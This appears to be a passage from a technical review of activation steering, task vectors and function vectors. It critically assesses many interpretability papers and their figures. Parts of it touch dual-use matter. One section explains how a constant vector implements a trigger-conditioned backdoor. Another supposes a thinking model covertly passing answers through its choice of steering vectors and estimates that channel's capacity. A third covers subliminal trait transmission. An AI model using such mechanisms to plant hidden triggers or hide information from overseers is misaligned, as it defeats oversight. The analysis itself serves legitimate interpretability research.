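Case swapping gives the clearest result. The model swaps case perfectly when given examples, and a task vector works well for uppercasing or lowercasing alone, but the vector for both directions gets only about half the answers right. Its wrong answers are usually the correct letter in the wrong case. Gerunds show the same pattern, with accuracy dropping from 0.80 to 0.41.

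Some of the other rows are weaker evidence because Llama gets only about half of the two-way questions right for French, "went" and "gone", even with examples in the prompt. When a task vector taken from such a prompt fails, much of the failure may come from the model's own difficulty with the task.

Dong and colleagues attribute the success of copying and antonyms to the two exceptions in their proposition, y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms. But a rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector a, so it could copy one letter, while copying the whole alphabet generally takes a matrix of much higher rank. For the same reason, it couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, which Llama's task vector does with 91% accuracy. If the simplified model were literally true, most of the one-way tasks in the table would be impossible too.

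The comparison with a single example also fits the measured results poorly. Llama 13B scored 56% on grammatical tasks with one real example in the prompt and 85% with a task vector and no examples. On translation, it scored 58% and 74%, respectively. A weighted sum of ten examples could be more informative than any one of them, but the vector clearly carries more information about the task than one ordinary example does.

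Another explanation fits both the successes and the failures. A real model doesn't have to build its answer from the examples, because its weights already contain ways to capitalise letters and translate words. One vector can select one of these operations. "Give the opposite" is a single operation that works in both directions, and so is copying. Case swapping may instead require the model to choose between capitalising and lowercasing depending on the letter. The two-neuron example earlier in this report showed that a constant vector can trigger such a choice if suitable neurons exist, so the failure of this vector in Llama doesn't show that no vector could work.

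### How the examples combine

Dong and colleagues' central idea, that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples, has support from larger models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate function vector for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. They then looked for weights w₁ to wₙ such that

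full function vector ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the vector from example i. The weights depended only on an example's position and were the same across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and accounted for at least 87.5% of its variance. Adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the original's effect.

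If case swapping works the same way, a mixed prompt produces a blend of a vector for capitals and a vector for small letters, which would explain why the model gets the letter right but the case wrong. In the full prompt, the model can avoid the blend because the last token can attend more to examples whose case matches the query. A vector taken from a prompt with a dummy query can't adjust to the real query. One could test this explanation by checking whether task vectors trigger opposite conversions when the dummy query is a capital and when it is a small letter.

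Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which two out of every three examples were ambiguous because they fitted more than one task, such as copying a word and changing its letters. The heads that make up the function vector attended more to the unambiguous examples. This difference was present even when the examples couldn't attend to each other, and it grew when they could. These changes in attention improved the resulting vector most consistently, while changes in the content that the heads collected had more mixed effects.

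### Using more than one vector

If one vector corresponds to one example, several vectors should help with two-way tasks. Dong and colleagues tried this by inserting a different task vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt. These are Llama 13B's accuracies on the two-way tasks:

| Examples in the prompt | No vector | One vector, last arrow | One vector per arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
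| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Each vector comes from its own ten-example prompt, so using more vectors also means using more examples. On translation and grammar, using multiple vectors was slightly worse than using one in three of the four comparisons for each, so the word "consistent", used for the gains in the paper's introduction, is too strong. If rank were the main obstacle, going from one vector to five should have helped the two-way tasks much more.

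Todd and colleagues combined function vectors from different tasks. In one test, the model had to read a list of countries and give the capital of the last one. They added the vector for giving the first country's capital to the vector for copying the last country, then subtracted the vector for copying the first country. In GPT-J, the resulting vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a function vector made directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt.

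This worked well for naming capital cities and capitalising words, but for translating the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, compared with 16% for the direct vector and 45% for the prompt. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. The poor French results could mean that the model separates selection from translation less cleanly, or that the French vector was too weak to still work after the vector arithmetic.

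### Which tasks work depends on the model

Vectors can trigger the past tense well in newer models, although GPT-J's vector recovered only 20% of the model's few-shot performance on that task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested twelve tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The past tense scored between 82% and 98%, and plurals between 85% and 100%. These scores are the best results over all layers and steering strengths, and the vectors are differences between the average hidden state with and without correct examples, rather than sums of selected heads.

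Nadaf predicted that three tasks on the letters of a word would fail or nearly fail, but only reversing a word stayed low, at 3% to 39%. Giving the first letter scored 36% to 78%. Capitalising a word scored 41% to 87% on Llama and Gemma, but at most 9% on Mistral. The largest gap between models was in naming a word's category, where base Gemma scored 90% and base Llama 8.5%. The same kind of vector can therefore succeed at a task in one model and fail at it in another of about the same size.

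Across the twelve tasks, the model's accuracy without any examples correlated strongly with steering accuracy (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than teach it new ones.

The correlation supports this conclusion less than it appears to. All of his prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so the vector doesn't have to identify the task by itself. Average steered accuracy also almost never fell below accuracy without the vector, so tasks that started with a high score would tend to end with one. The vectors still raised accuracy by 25 to 41 points on average over the prompt alone, depending on the model.

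A function vector can't always trigger a task that the model can do from a few-shot prompt. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors on two tasks, using sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word, here "not", and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates, here "call customer service often". They scored the vectors only on sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples in the prompt.

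The best function and task vectors recovered about 90% of few-shot performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B, a more recent model, when the task was to find the negation word. They recovered between 0% and 50% when the task was to extract the scope of the negation. Qwen's few-shot accuracy was higher for the scope (76%) than for the negation word (64%), so a lack of few-shot skill doesn't explain the difference.

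Finding the negation word may be easier for a vector than it sounds. Yanaka and Yamamoto used only sentences with "not", "no" or "n't", and a vector that raised the scores of these three answers could do well without depending on the sentence. The scope has no such shortcut, because the same word can fall inside it in one sentence and outside it in another. Scope answers are also often several words long, but length can't be the only problem, because the vectors did poorly even when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. Few-shot accuracy in that format was also low, though, at 25% for GPT-J and 33% for Qwen.

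Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing the whole state removes what the model had already computed at the last token, while adding a vector leaves it in place. If so, some failures of function vectors come from these earlier results, and a better vector might not fix them.

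## Whether steering changes the state that later layers compute from

A vector can change a model's answer in more than one way. Suppose a model keeps a running total and writes it down after each step. It has just written 8, the next instruction is "add 4", and an added vector makes it write 13 instead of 12. The vector may only have raised the score of "13". It may have changed how later layers work, so that their results are one too high. Or it may have changed the stored total from 8 to 9, and the model then added 4 as usual.

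These explanations make different predictions if we replace "add 4" with "double it". A raised score for "13" still favours 13, layers that overshoot by one give 17, and a stored total of 9 gives 18. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds a general test on this idea. Two internal states can lead to the same answer now but to different answers when the model must later compare, invert or update what it has stored. The paper therefore counts two states as equivalent only if they lead to similar outputs across many later instructions.

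Models can compute from a changed value when that value is written in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) altered a number in the models' written reasoning, and the models continued from the new number, ignoring their earlier steps. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) edited only the activations and left the text unchanged.

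### A task in which the order of moves matters

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a short sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The moves come from a group, a set of moves that one can combine and undo. The researchers used two groups with eight states each.

The dihedral group D₈ describes the eight ways to fit a square card back into its outline. The basic moves are a quarter turn and a flip. The visible part of the state is two bits, which record whether the number of quarter turns so far is odd and whether the number of flips is odd. Neither bit depends on the order of the moves. But the card's final position does, because a turn followed by a flip leaves it half a turn away from where a flip followed by a turn would. A third bit, the hidden bit, records this difference.

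The quaternion group Q₈ has the same visible part but a different rule for the hidden bit. Two flips of the card cancel out, for instance, whereas making the corresponding move twice in Q₈ reverses the hidden bit. In both groups the update has the form

new hidden bit = old hidden bit + c(m, v), where 1 + 1 counts as 0

Here m is the move, v is the visible part of the state, and c is 0 or 1 depending on both.

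The task is small, but it resembles many others because each move is a permutation of the eight states. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) calls composing permutations a natural model for state tracking in general, because problems such as evaluating Boolean expressions reduce to it.

### Editing the stored bit

Shih and colleagues edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token that spells out the current hidden bit. Let μ(s) be the average activation there in state s, and let s̃ be the state with the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit. The edit is

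h becomes h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace of at most 16 dimensions. The text still shows the old bit.

The next hidden bit followed the edited state on 80% of test items in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. With control edits of the same rank, made in random directions or outside the chosen subspace, it did so on only about 2% of items, so the model almost always kept computing from the original state. In a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, the edit succeeded on 93% and 94% of items.

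The edit worked only in the model trained on written traces. It left agreement near chance in the original Qwen model and in a version trained only on final answers. A simple classifier could read the current bit from the activations of all three models, because the bit is the token itself, but only the model trained on traces used it to compute the next state.

Two controls tested whether the edit only supplied an answer. In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move to one that required the opposite hidden bit. The model gave the bit required by the new move more often than the bit required by the original move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. In the conflicting-continuation control, they copied in an activation from another sequence that had reached the edited state but continued with a different hidden bit. The model's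 answer matched the actual next move on 80% of items in Q₈ and 90% in D₈, and matched the copied continuation on the rest.

These results rule out a fixed push towards one answer. But the hidden bit has no counterpart to "double it", because under the update formula, reversing the old bit reverses the new one for every move. Layers that computed the original result and then reversed it would therefore also pass both controls. The better evidence for a stored value is that the edit is the natural difference between the two values, and that later layers read it from the edited token. In Q₈, blocking a single attention connection from that token at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In D₈, the effect was spread over more connections. No single connection accounted for more than 24% of it, and four together accounted for 69%.

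The change also lasted when the model wrote its own traces. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in Q₈ and 85% in D₈. The effect on the next step in Q₈ was weaker than before, at 66%, below the 70% threshold for success that Shih and colleagues had set.

### The successful edit is additive but not constant

Like steering, this edit adds a vector, but the vector depends on the current state. The edit adds the difference that turns 0 into 1 when the hidden bit is 0, and subtracts it when the bit is 1. When both values are equally common, these shifts average to zero, so the constant share of the edit is zero.

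As with case swapping, a constant vector can't reverse the bit at the edited site, but a small input-dependent edit might. The effect reached full strength with one direction in Q₈ and two in D₈, so a low-rank activation edit that reads the bit and reverses it would need very few directions.

Shih and colleagues also used a function vector, built from the mean outputs of five attention heads, to try to change the bit in the Q₈ model. They calculated a separate vector for each visible value and reversed its sign when the bit had to change the other way, so this wasn't a constant vector either. The function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of test items, compared with 80% for the direct edit.

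Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector doesn't directly write the stored bit, because only 6% to 13% of its squared length lies in the subspace they had edited. That percentage understates the overlap because it ignores the vector's length. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the typical cosine between the two is 0.254, so the function vector moves the activation about 0.56 times as far in the direct edit's direction as the direct edit does. This movement could account for part of the function vector's success. Removing this component and measuring the effect of the rest would show whether it does.

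### Comparing a function vector with the model's own activation

Ordinary word tasks have no stored value with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test. If a function vector works by recreating the activation the model produces when it performs the task, copying in that activation should work too. The vector should also work when scaled to the length of the natural change in activation.

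The task for Qwen2.5 7B was turning verbs into the past tense, and the task for Llama 3.1 8B was translating English into Spanish. Each test question came with ten worked examples, with the answers either correct or shuffled among them. All edits began from the shuffled prompt and changed only the last token's activation, at block 7 in Qwen or block 8 in Llama. The score was the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative answer.

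Shih and colleagues copied in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen block and every later block. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. The table is scaled so that each of these gains equals 1.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen block and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
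| Correct prompt's activation, chosen block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, stretched to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, stretched | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

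Copying the model's own activation at one block achieved less than 2% of the reference gain. The function vectors achieved 54% and 82%, but were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled to natural length, they had almost no effect. So at these two sites, effective steering doesn't recreate the activation that the correct prompt produces.

The vectors may still resemble something the model produces without steering. Qwen's vector comes from heads in layers 16 to 18 and Llama's from a head in layer 13, but Shih and colleagues added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8. When the model runs on the correct prompt, it hasn't yet computed those heads' outputs at that depth, so its activation there can't contain them. A better test would make the comparison after those heads.

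Overwriting a single state did work for Hendel and colleagues, but they used the layer where overwriting worked best and a prompt without examples. Shih and colleagues used the layer where the function vector worked best, and their prompt contained shuffled examples that later layers could still attend to.

The vectors' extreme lengths also depend partly on the chosen steering strengths, 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Todd and colleagues add their function vectors without such a multiplier. At a strength of 1, the steering vectors would be about 5 times the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times in Llama.

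The reference also overwrites the last token's activation at the final block, so the model's next-token prediction is copied from the correct prompt. This makes the reference useful for judging the size of an effect, but it doesn't show that the earlier activations would have been enough.

### Direction, persistence and labels

The last four rows of the table show how much the vector's direction matters. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, another task's function vector helped slightly more than the right one, and a random direction helped a little. Adding a large vector in Qwen may simply weaken the influence of the shuffled examples, which would favour the right answer without conveying the task. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it covers only one task and one layer per model, which is too little to establish a general difference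 between Qwen and Llama.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual block and subtracted it at a later one, so the only change left was what the layers in between had computed in response. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting task state, the vector's effect should remain after the subtraction.

The test used 14 vectors covering four word tasks. In every case, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect until late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction was delayed until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. There was no evidence that early layers quickly convert the vector into an independent task state. One explanation is that the vector substitutes for the outputs of the heads it came from. Later layers would normally read those outputs, so the vector would have to remain in the residual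 stream until those layers read it.

Shih and colleagues also asked whether the vector means "give the correct answer". They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched the labels. A signal for correctness should favour whichever label is now correct. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ its effect on the same margin when label 1 is correct. The part of the effect that follows correctness is

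S = (g₀ − g₁)/2

An abstract signal for the correct answer should make S positive, but S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. Part of the effect also stayed with the same label after the switch. These results rule out such a signal, but a vector could still select "translate into Spanish" without helping the model choose between arbitrary labels.

### When the task information is in several places

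Copying one activation can also fail because the model stores the information elsewhere. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of one task and tried to make it perform another by copying in activations from prompts for that second task. Copying at the last token of the examples never worked at any of the 28 layers, although a simple classifier identified the task from that token every time. Copying at all the answer tokens together at layer 8 made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it in 94% of cases.

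That was one of the best pairs of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%, and transfer worked mainly between tasks whose answers had the same format. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word reduced transfer to zero. Cheng and Zhang also made their single-position replacements at the last token of the examples and the first token of the question, rather than at the end of the prompt, where function vectors are added. The title of their paper is therefore broader than what they tested.

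Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, did test the end of the prompt. In Llama 7B, a single state copied from there was enough to make the model name capitals. It wasn't enough for a rule that the model could learn only from several examples, such as answering 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. With strings made of the letters a and b, these were the accuracies:

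| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 78% |
| One state copied from the end of the prompt | 57% |
| The average of such states over many prompts | 61% |
| The states at every example's answer, copied into a prompt with random answers | 66% |

Guessing would give 50%, so copying the answer states helps but recovers only part of the skill. On a similar task with single digits, the averaged state gave 62% and the answer states gave 60%.

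The information may also be spread over several layers. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small three-layer transformers formed a distinct task vector in the second-to-last layer, but no single layer stood out in deeper transformers.

If the model has already combined the examples at the last token, one steering vector there can carry the result. But if the model draws on different examples for different questions at that token, a vector fixed in advance can't reproduce that choice by itself. The states at the examples' answer tokens come before the question, so they don't depend on it. A developer could therefore supply these states as a fixed set of vectors, one per example, and let the model's attention select among them, much as it does with the vectors in prefix-tuning.

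### Unnatural activations and interchangeable vectors

Later layers can still compute normally from an activation that the model would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often push activations outside their usual range. They call this shift harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, since the edit can then give the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

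Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to which case applies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four models to include pathways that were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, then checked which successful edits depended on those pathways. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing at identifying these edits in all four models.

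In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the edits had to avoid the main directions in which activations normally vary. Liu and Chen multiplied a natural difference between averages by at most 5 before adding it, so their results provide little evidence about vectors 77 times as large as the natural change.

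*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. There are countably many prompts, while a vector can move an activation to any of a continuum of points. But the proof applies even to a tiny vector with no visible effect, so it doesn't show whether the model processes a steered activation like one produced by a prompt.

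Even if a vector has the intended effect, other vectors may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive this from a linear approximation. If J is the matrix that turns small changes in the activation into changes in the output scores, then steering adds about mJv to the scores. For any vector n with Jn = 0,

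J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. If J ignores one coordinate, for example, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) are interchangeable even though they point in very different directions.

The algebra is correct, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and n has to satisfy the equation for every prompt. A model also has many more output scores than activation coordinates, so every direction could have some effect on the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how much activations vary over 200 prompts, but they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection between the two. Later layers could respond strongly to a direction in which activations seldom vary.

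In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, changed the trait scores by an average of only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The outputs therefore differed substantially, even where the trait scores were similar.

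They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) yet produced similar scores. This could mean that the vectors differ mainly in directions that don't affect sentiment, or that neither changed the score much. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a change in a trait score doesn't identify one direction as the model's own representation of that trait. The Qwen results of Shih and colleagues also support this, since a vector made for another task improved results on the past-tense task at least as much as the past-tense vector did.

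## Fine-tuned behaviours that a constant vector reproduces

Some LoRAs act almost like constant vectors, so a steering vector can replace them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such LoRAs in models that had learned something from fine-tuning that no single training example contained.

In one task, the training data gives distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model must then identify the city. In another, the data gives inputs and outputs of a function with a made-up name, and the model must describe the function. In a third, the model learns to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option across many scenarios, and must then report its own attitude to risk. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt.

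### Replacing a LoRA with its average shift

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B. A LoRA on one matrix in a well-chosen layer did at least as well on these tests as LoRAs in all layers, which rarely identified the city or the function. Editing a single matrix also makes the shift easy to measure. Wang and colleagues recorded it at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs of shifts. Almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

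This shows that the shifts lie along one line, but not that they are constant. A LoRA that added p to half the tokens and −p to the other half would pass the same test, although its constant share would be zero. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a gate could vary the size of the shifts a great deal without affecting the result.

Replacing the LoRA with a constant vector is a stricter test. Wang and colleagues averaged the directions of the LoRA's shifts, scaled the result to the mean shift along that direction, and added the vector unconditionally. For the function 3x + 2, vectors added in early layers still produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably than the LoRA did.

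The researchers then trained steering vectors from scratch. The vectors matched or outperformed the LoRAs on the risk, cities and functions tasks. For the risk task, the researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer. For cities and functions, they added it only at the codename's tokens, so they chose by hand where it applied. A constant vector is enough at those tokens because "City 12345" always stands for the same city.

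A city vector can also be computed by subtracting the average activation on "City 12345" from the average activation on "London". This difference worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from such differences. Vectors trained from different random starting points also differed greatly from each other, so here too very different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

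### A backdoor without a gate

In a fourth task, the model has to choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. A single vector, always added at the last token, reached about 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, even though the task seems to rule out a constant vector.

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the attention term vᵀMxⱼ from earlier, which raises the score of some keys and not others. Suppose a prompt has ten ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with equal scores. The trigger gets 9% of the attention. If the vector adds 4 to the trigger's score, its share rises to 85%, and the head copies the trigger's value into the last position. In a prompt without the trigger, the ten ordinary tokens get 10% each with or without the vector. The same vector therefore changes where the head attends only when the prompt contains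 the trigger.

When the researchers replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the unsteered model, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. The task also produced no out-of-context reasoning. The model did worse than the original model when asked whether it had a backdoor, both with the vector and with the LoRA.

### When the average is the wrong constant

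If the average shift fails to reproduce a behaviour, another constant vector may still succeed. The clearest measurements come from image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise a score called a reward. They compared the average shift with vectors trained to make the original model's output match the improved model's. Both kinds of vector are the same for every prompt and token, though they change between the early and late steps of generating an image. The table gives the percentage of the reward improvement that each kind recovered.

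| What the reward measures | Average shift | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference (PickScore, SD3.5-M) | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Human preference (HPSv2.1, FLUX.1) | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Correct text in the image | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Correct objects and layout | 12.2 | 95.9 |

The average shift is the constant vector closest to the shifts that fine-tuning causes in the activations, but it may not be the best one for reproducing the behaviour, because later layers may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. For text in images, the trained vectors kept 96% of their gain when their component along the average shift was removed.

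The image tokens get the wording of the text from the prompt through attention, not from these vectors, which contain no information about it. When Meral and colleagues had the image tokens attend to the keys and values of the unsteered prompt instead, most of the improvement in text rendering disappeared.

### One vector per layer for mathematics

The most demanding test so far in language models is mathematical reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector at the end of each layer. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution earns a reward if its boxed answer is correct. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a total of 131,072, which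 Sinii and colleagues report as about 0.0016% extra parameters.

The table shows accuracies in per cent on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems), with training and testing on the same dataset.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
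| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieve most of the improvement in all eight rows, but in five of them they score 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning. The LoRA beats the vectors in six rows. Sinii and colleagues write that the LoRA always closes the remaining gap, but with the base Llama model it is still 2 to 3 points below full fine-tuning.

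Their follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), reports closer scores for the two methods, averaged over six harder benchmarks. The vectors scored 42.9 on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, compared with 43.8 for full fine-tuning, and 25.8 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 26.4.

Some of the improvement is not new mathematical ability, because the starting scores understate what the models could already do. A correct solution without a boxed answer counts as a failure, which is probably much of the reason base Llama scores only 1% on GSM8K. Random sampling also lowers the starting scores. In the follow-up, Llama Instruct scored 11.7 when it sampled words according to their probabilities and 21.5 when it always took the most probable word. That difference is two thirds of the 14.7 points that full fine-tuning added to the sampled score. For Qwen, it is about a third.

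### What the trained vectors do

Sinii and colleagues interpreted the vectors by comparing each one with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary, then asking a language model to group the closest matches. In Llama Instruct, the vector at layer 2 matched programming terms and proper names, the one at layer 17 matched words such as "correctness" and "derive", and the one at layer 30 matched "because" and "therefore". They saw this as a progression towards checking and connecting steps. But the comparison ignores what later layers do to a vector, so it reveals little about what the layer 2 vector does.

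The follow-up tested the effects by training a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, vectors at the best layers scored about 40, compared with 14.3 for the untrained model under the same sampling. A vector at the last layer scored 29.4. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only raise or lower token scores, and it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the vector favoured "Step" as the opening, and the effect was weaker.

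The vector one layer earlier scored 36.9 in Qwen. Sinii and colleagues added it at different points in the one block it still passes through, to find which part mattered. When the vector skipped the attention layer, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so much of the effect comes from the MLP or from the direct path to the output. In Qwen, the rest came through the values of one attention head. That contribution is constant, like any steering vector's direct effect through the values, and a vector trained directly after the attention layer did just as well. Vectors in the middle layers gave the best results, but nobody has yet traced how they work.

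### Who decides when to steer

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the ability to take reasoning steps, such as checking a result or backtracking, from the choice of when to take them. They paired a base model with a "thinking" model, a version of it trained to reason at length. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each category.

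To solve a problem, both models read the text written so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's activation determines the category, and the base model continues with that category's vector added, at a strength set by a small trained network. These are the accuracies for three thinking models built on Qwen2.5 32B:

| Thinking model | Training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking |
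|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill | imitating another model | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| R1-Distill | imitating another model | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ | both | GSM8K | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 |
| QwQ | both | MATH500 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

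Across four model sizes and three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but that matches their table only if QwQ is included. The four models trained only by imitation average 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches new kinds of step. They acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could instead mean that their training failed to find good vectors.

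The thinking model determines when to steer and which category to use, and its solutions provided the training signal for the vectors and their strengths. The hybrid is therefore a gated edit whose gate is an entire second model. In two of the model pairs, steering at random positions cut the recovery from about 77% to −8% in one and 28% in the other, and choosing the category at random cut it to between 20% and 28%.

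The thinking model could pass answers to the hybrid through its choice of vectors, though nothing suggests that it does. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't, since the successful hybrids steer only 5% to 12% of tokens, but this argument is weak. Fifty choices among ten categories can carry about 166 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10.

Sinii and colleagues' vectors are better evidence about timing, because they are always on and work without a second model. Any variation in when the steered model checks its work or changes course must come from how the frozen layers respond to the text. So a base model may need less help with timing than the hybrid's results suggest, at least on these benchmarks.

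### Traits passed on through number sequences

Constant shifts also help explain a strange result called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with the instruction "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. A "student", a copy of the teacher without the instruction, trains on these numbers and afterwards often names cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction acts like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector by imitating the teacher.

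Blank and colleagues measured the average change in activation that the instruction caused in the teacher and that fine-tuning with a rank-8 LoRA caused in the student, using the same prompts for both. The cosine similarity between these two vectors rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the preference almost entirely failed to pass to the student. It did pass on when they gave the teacher the vector in place of the instruction.

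The student's vector accounts for less of the effect of fine-tuning. Adding it to the original model made the preference much more common, but in Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning increased it more. Resetting the fine-tuned student's activation along the vector's direction removed just over half of the effect.

A short calculation suggests why numbers can transmit a vector that has nothing to do with numbers. Let the teacher add a small vector v, and let the student train a vector u, starting from zero. The student's loss exceeds its minimum by approximately

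½(v − u)ᵀG(v − u)
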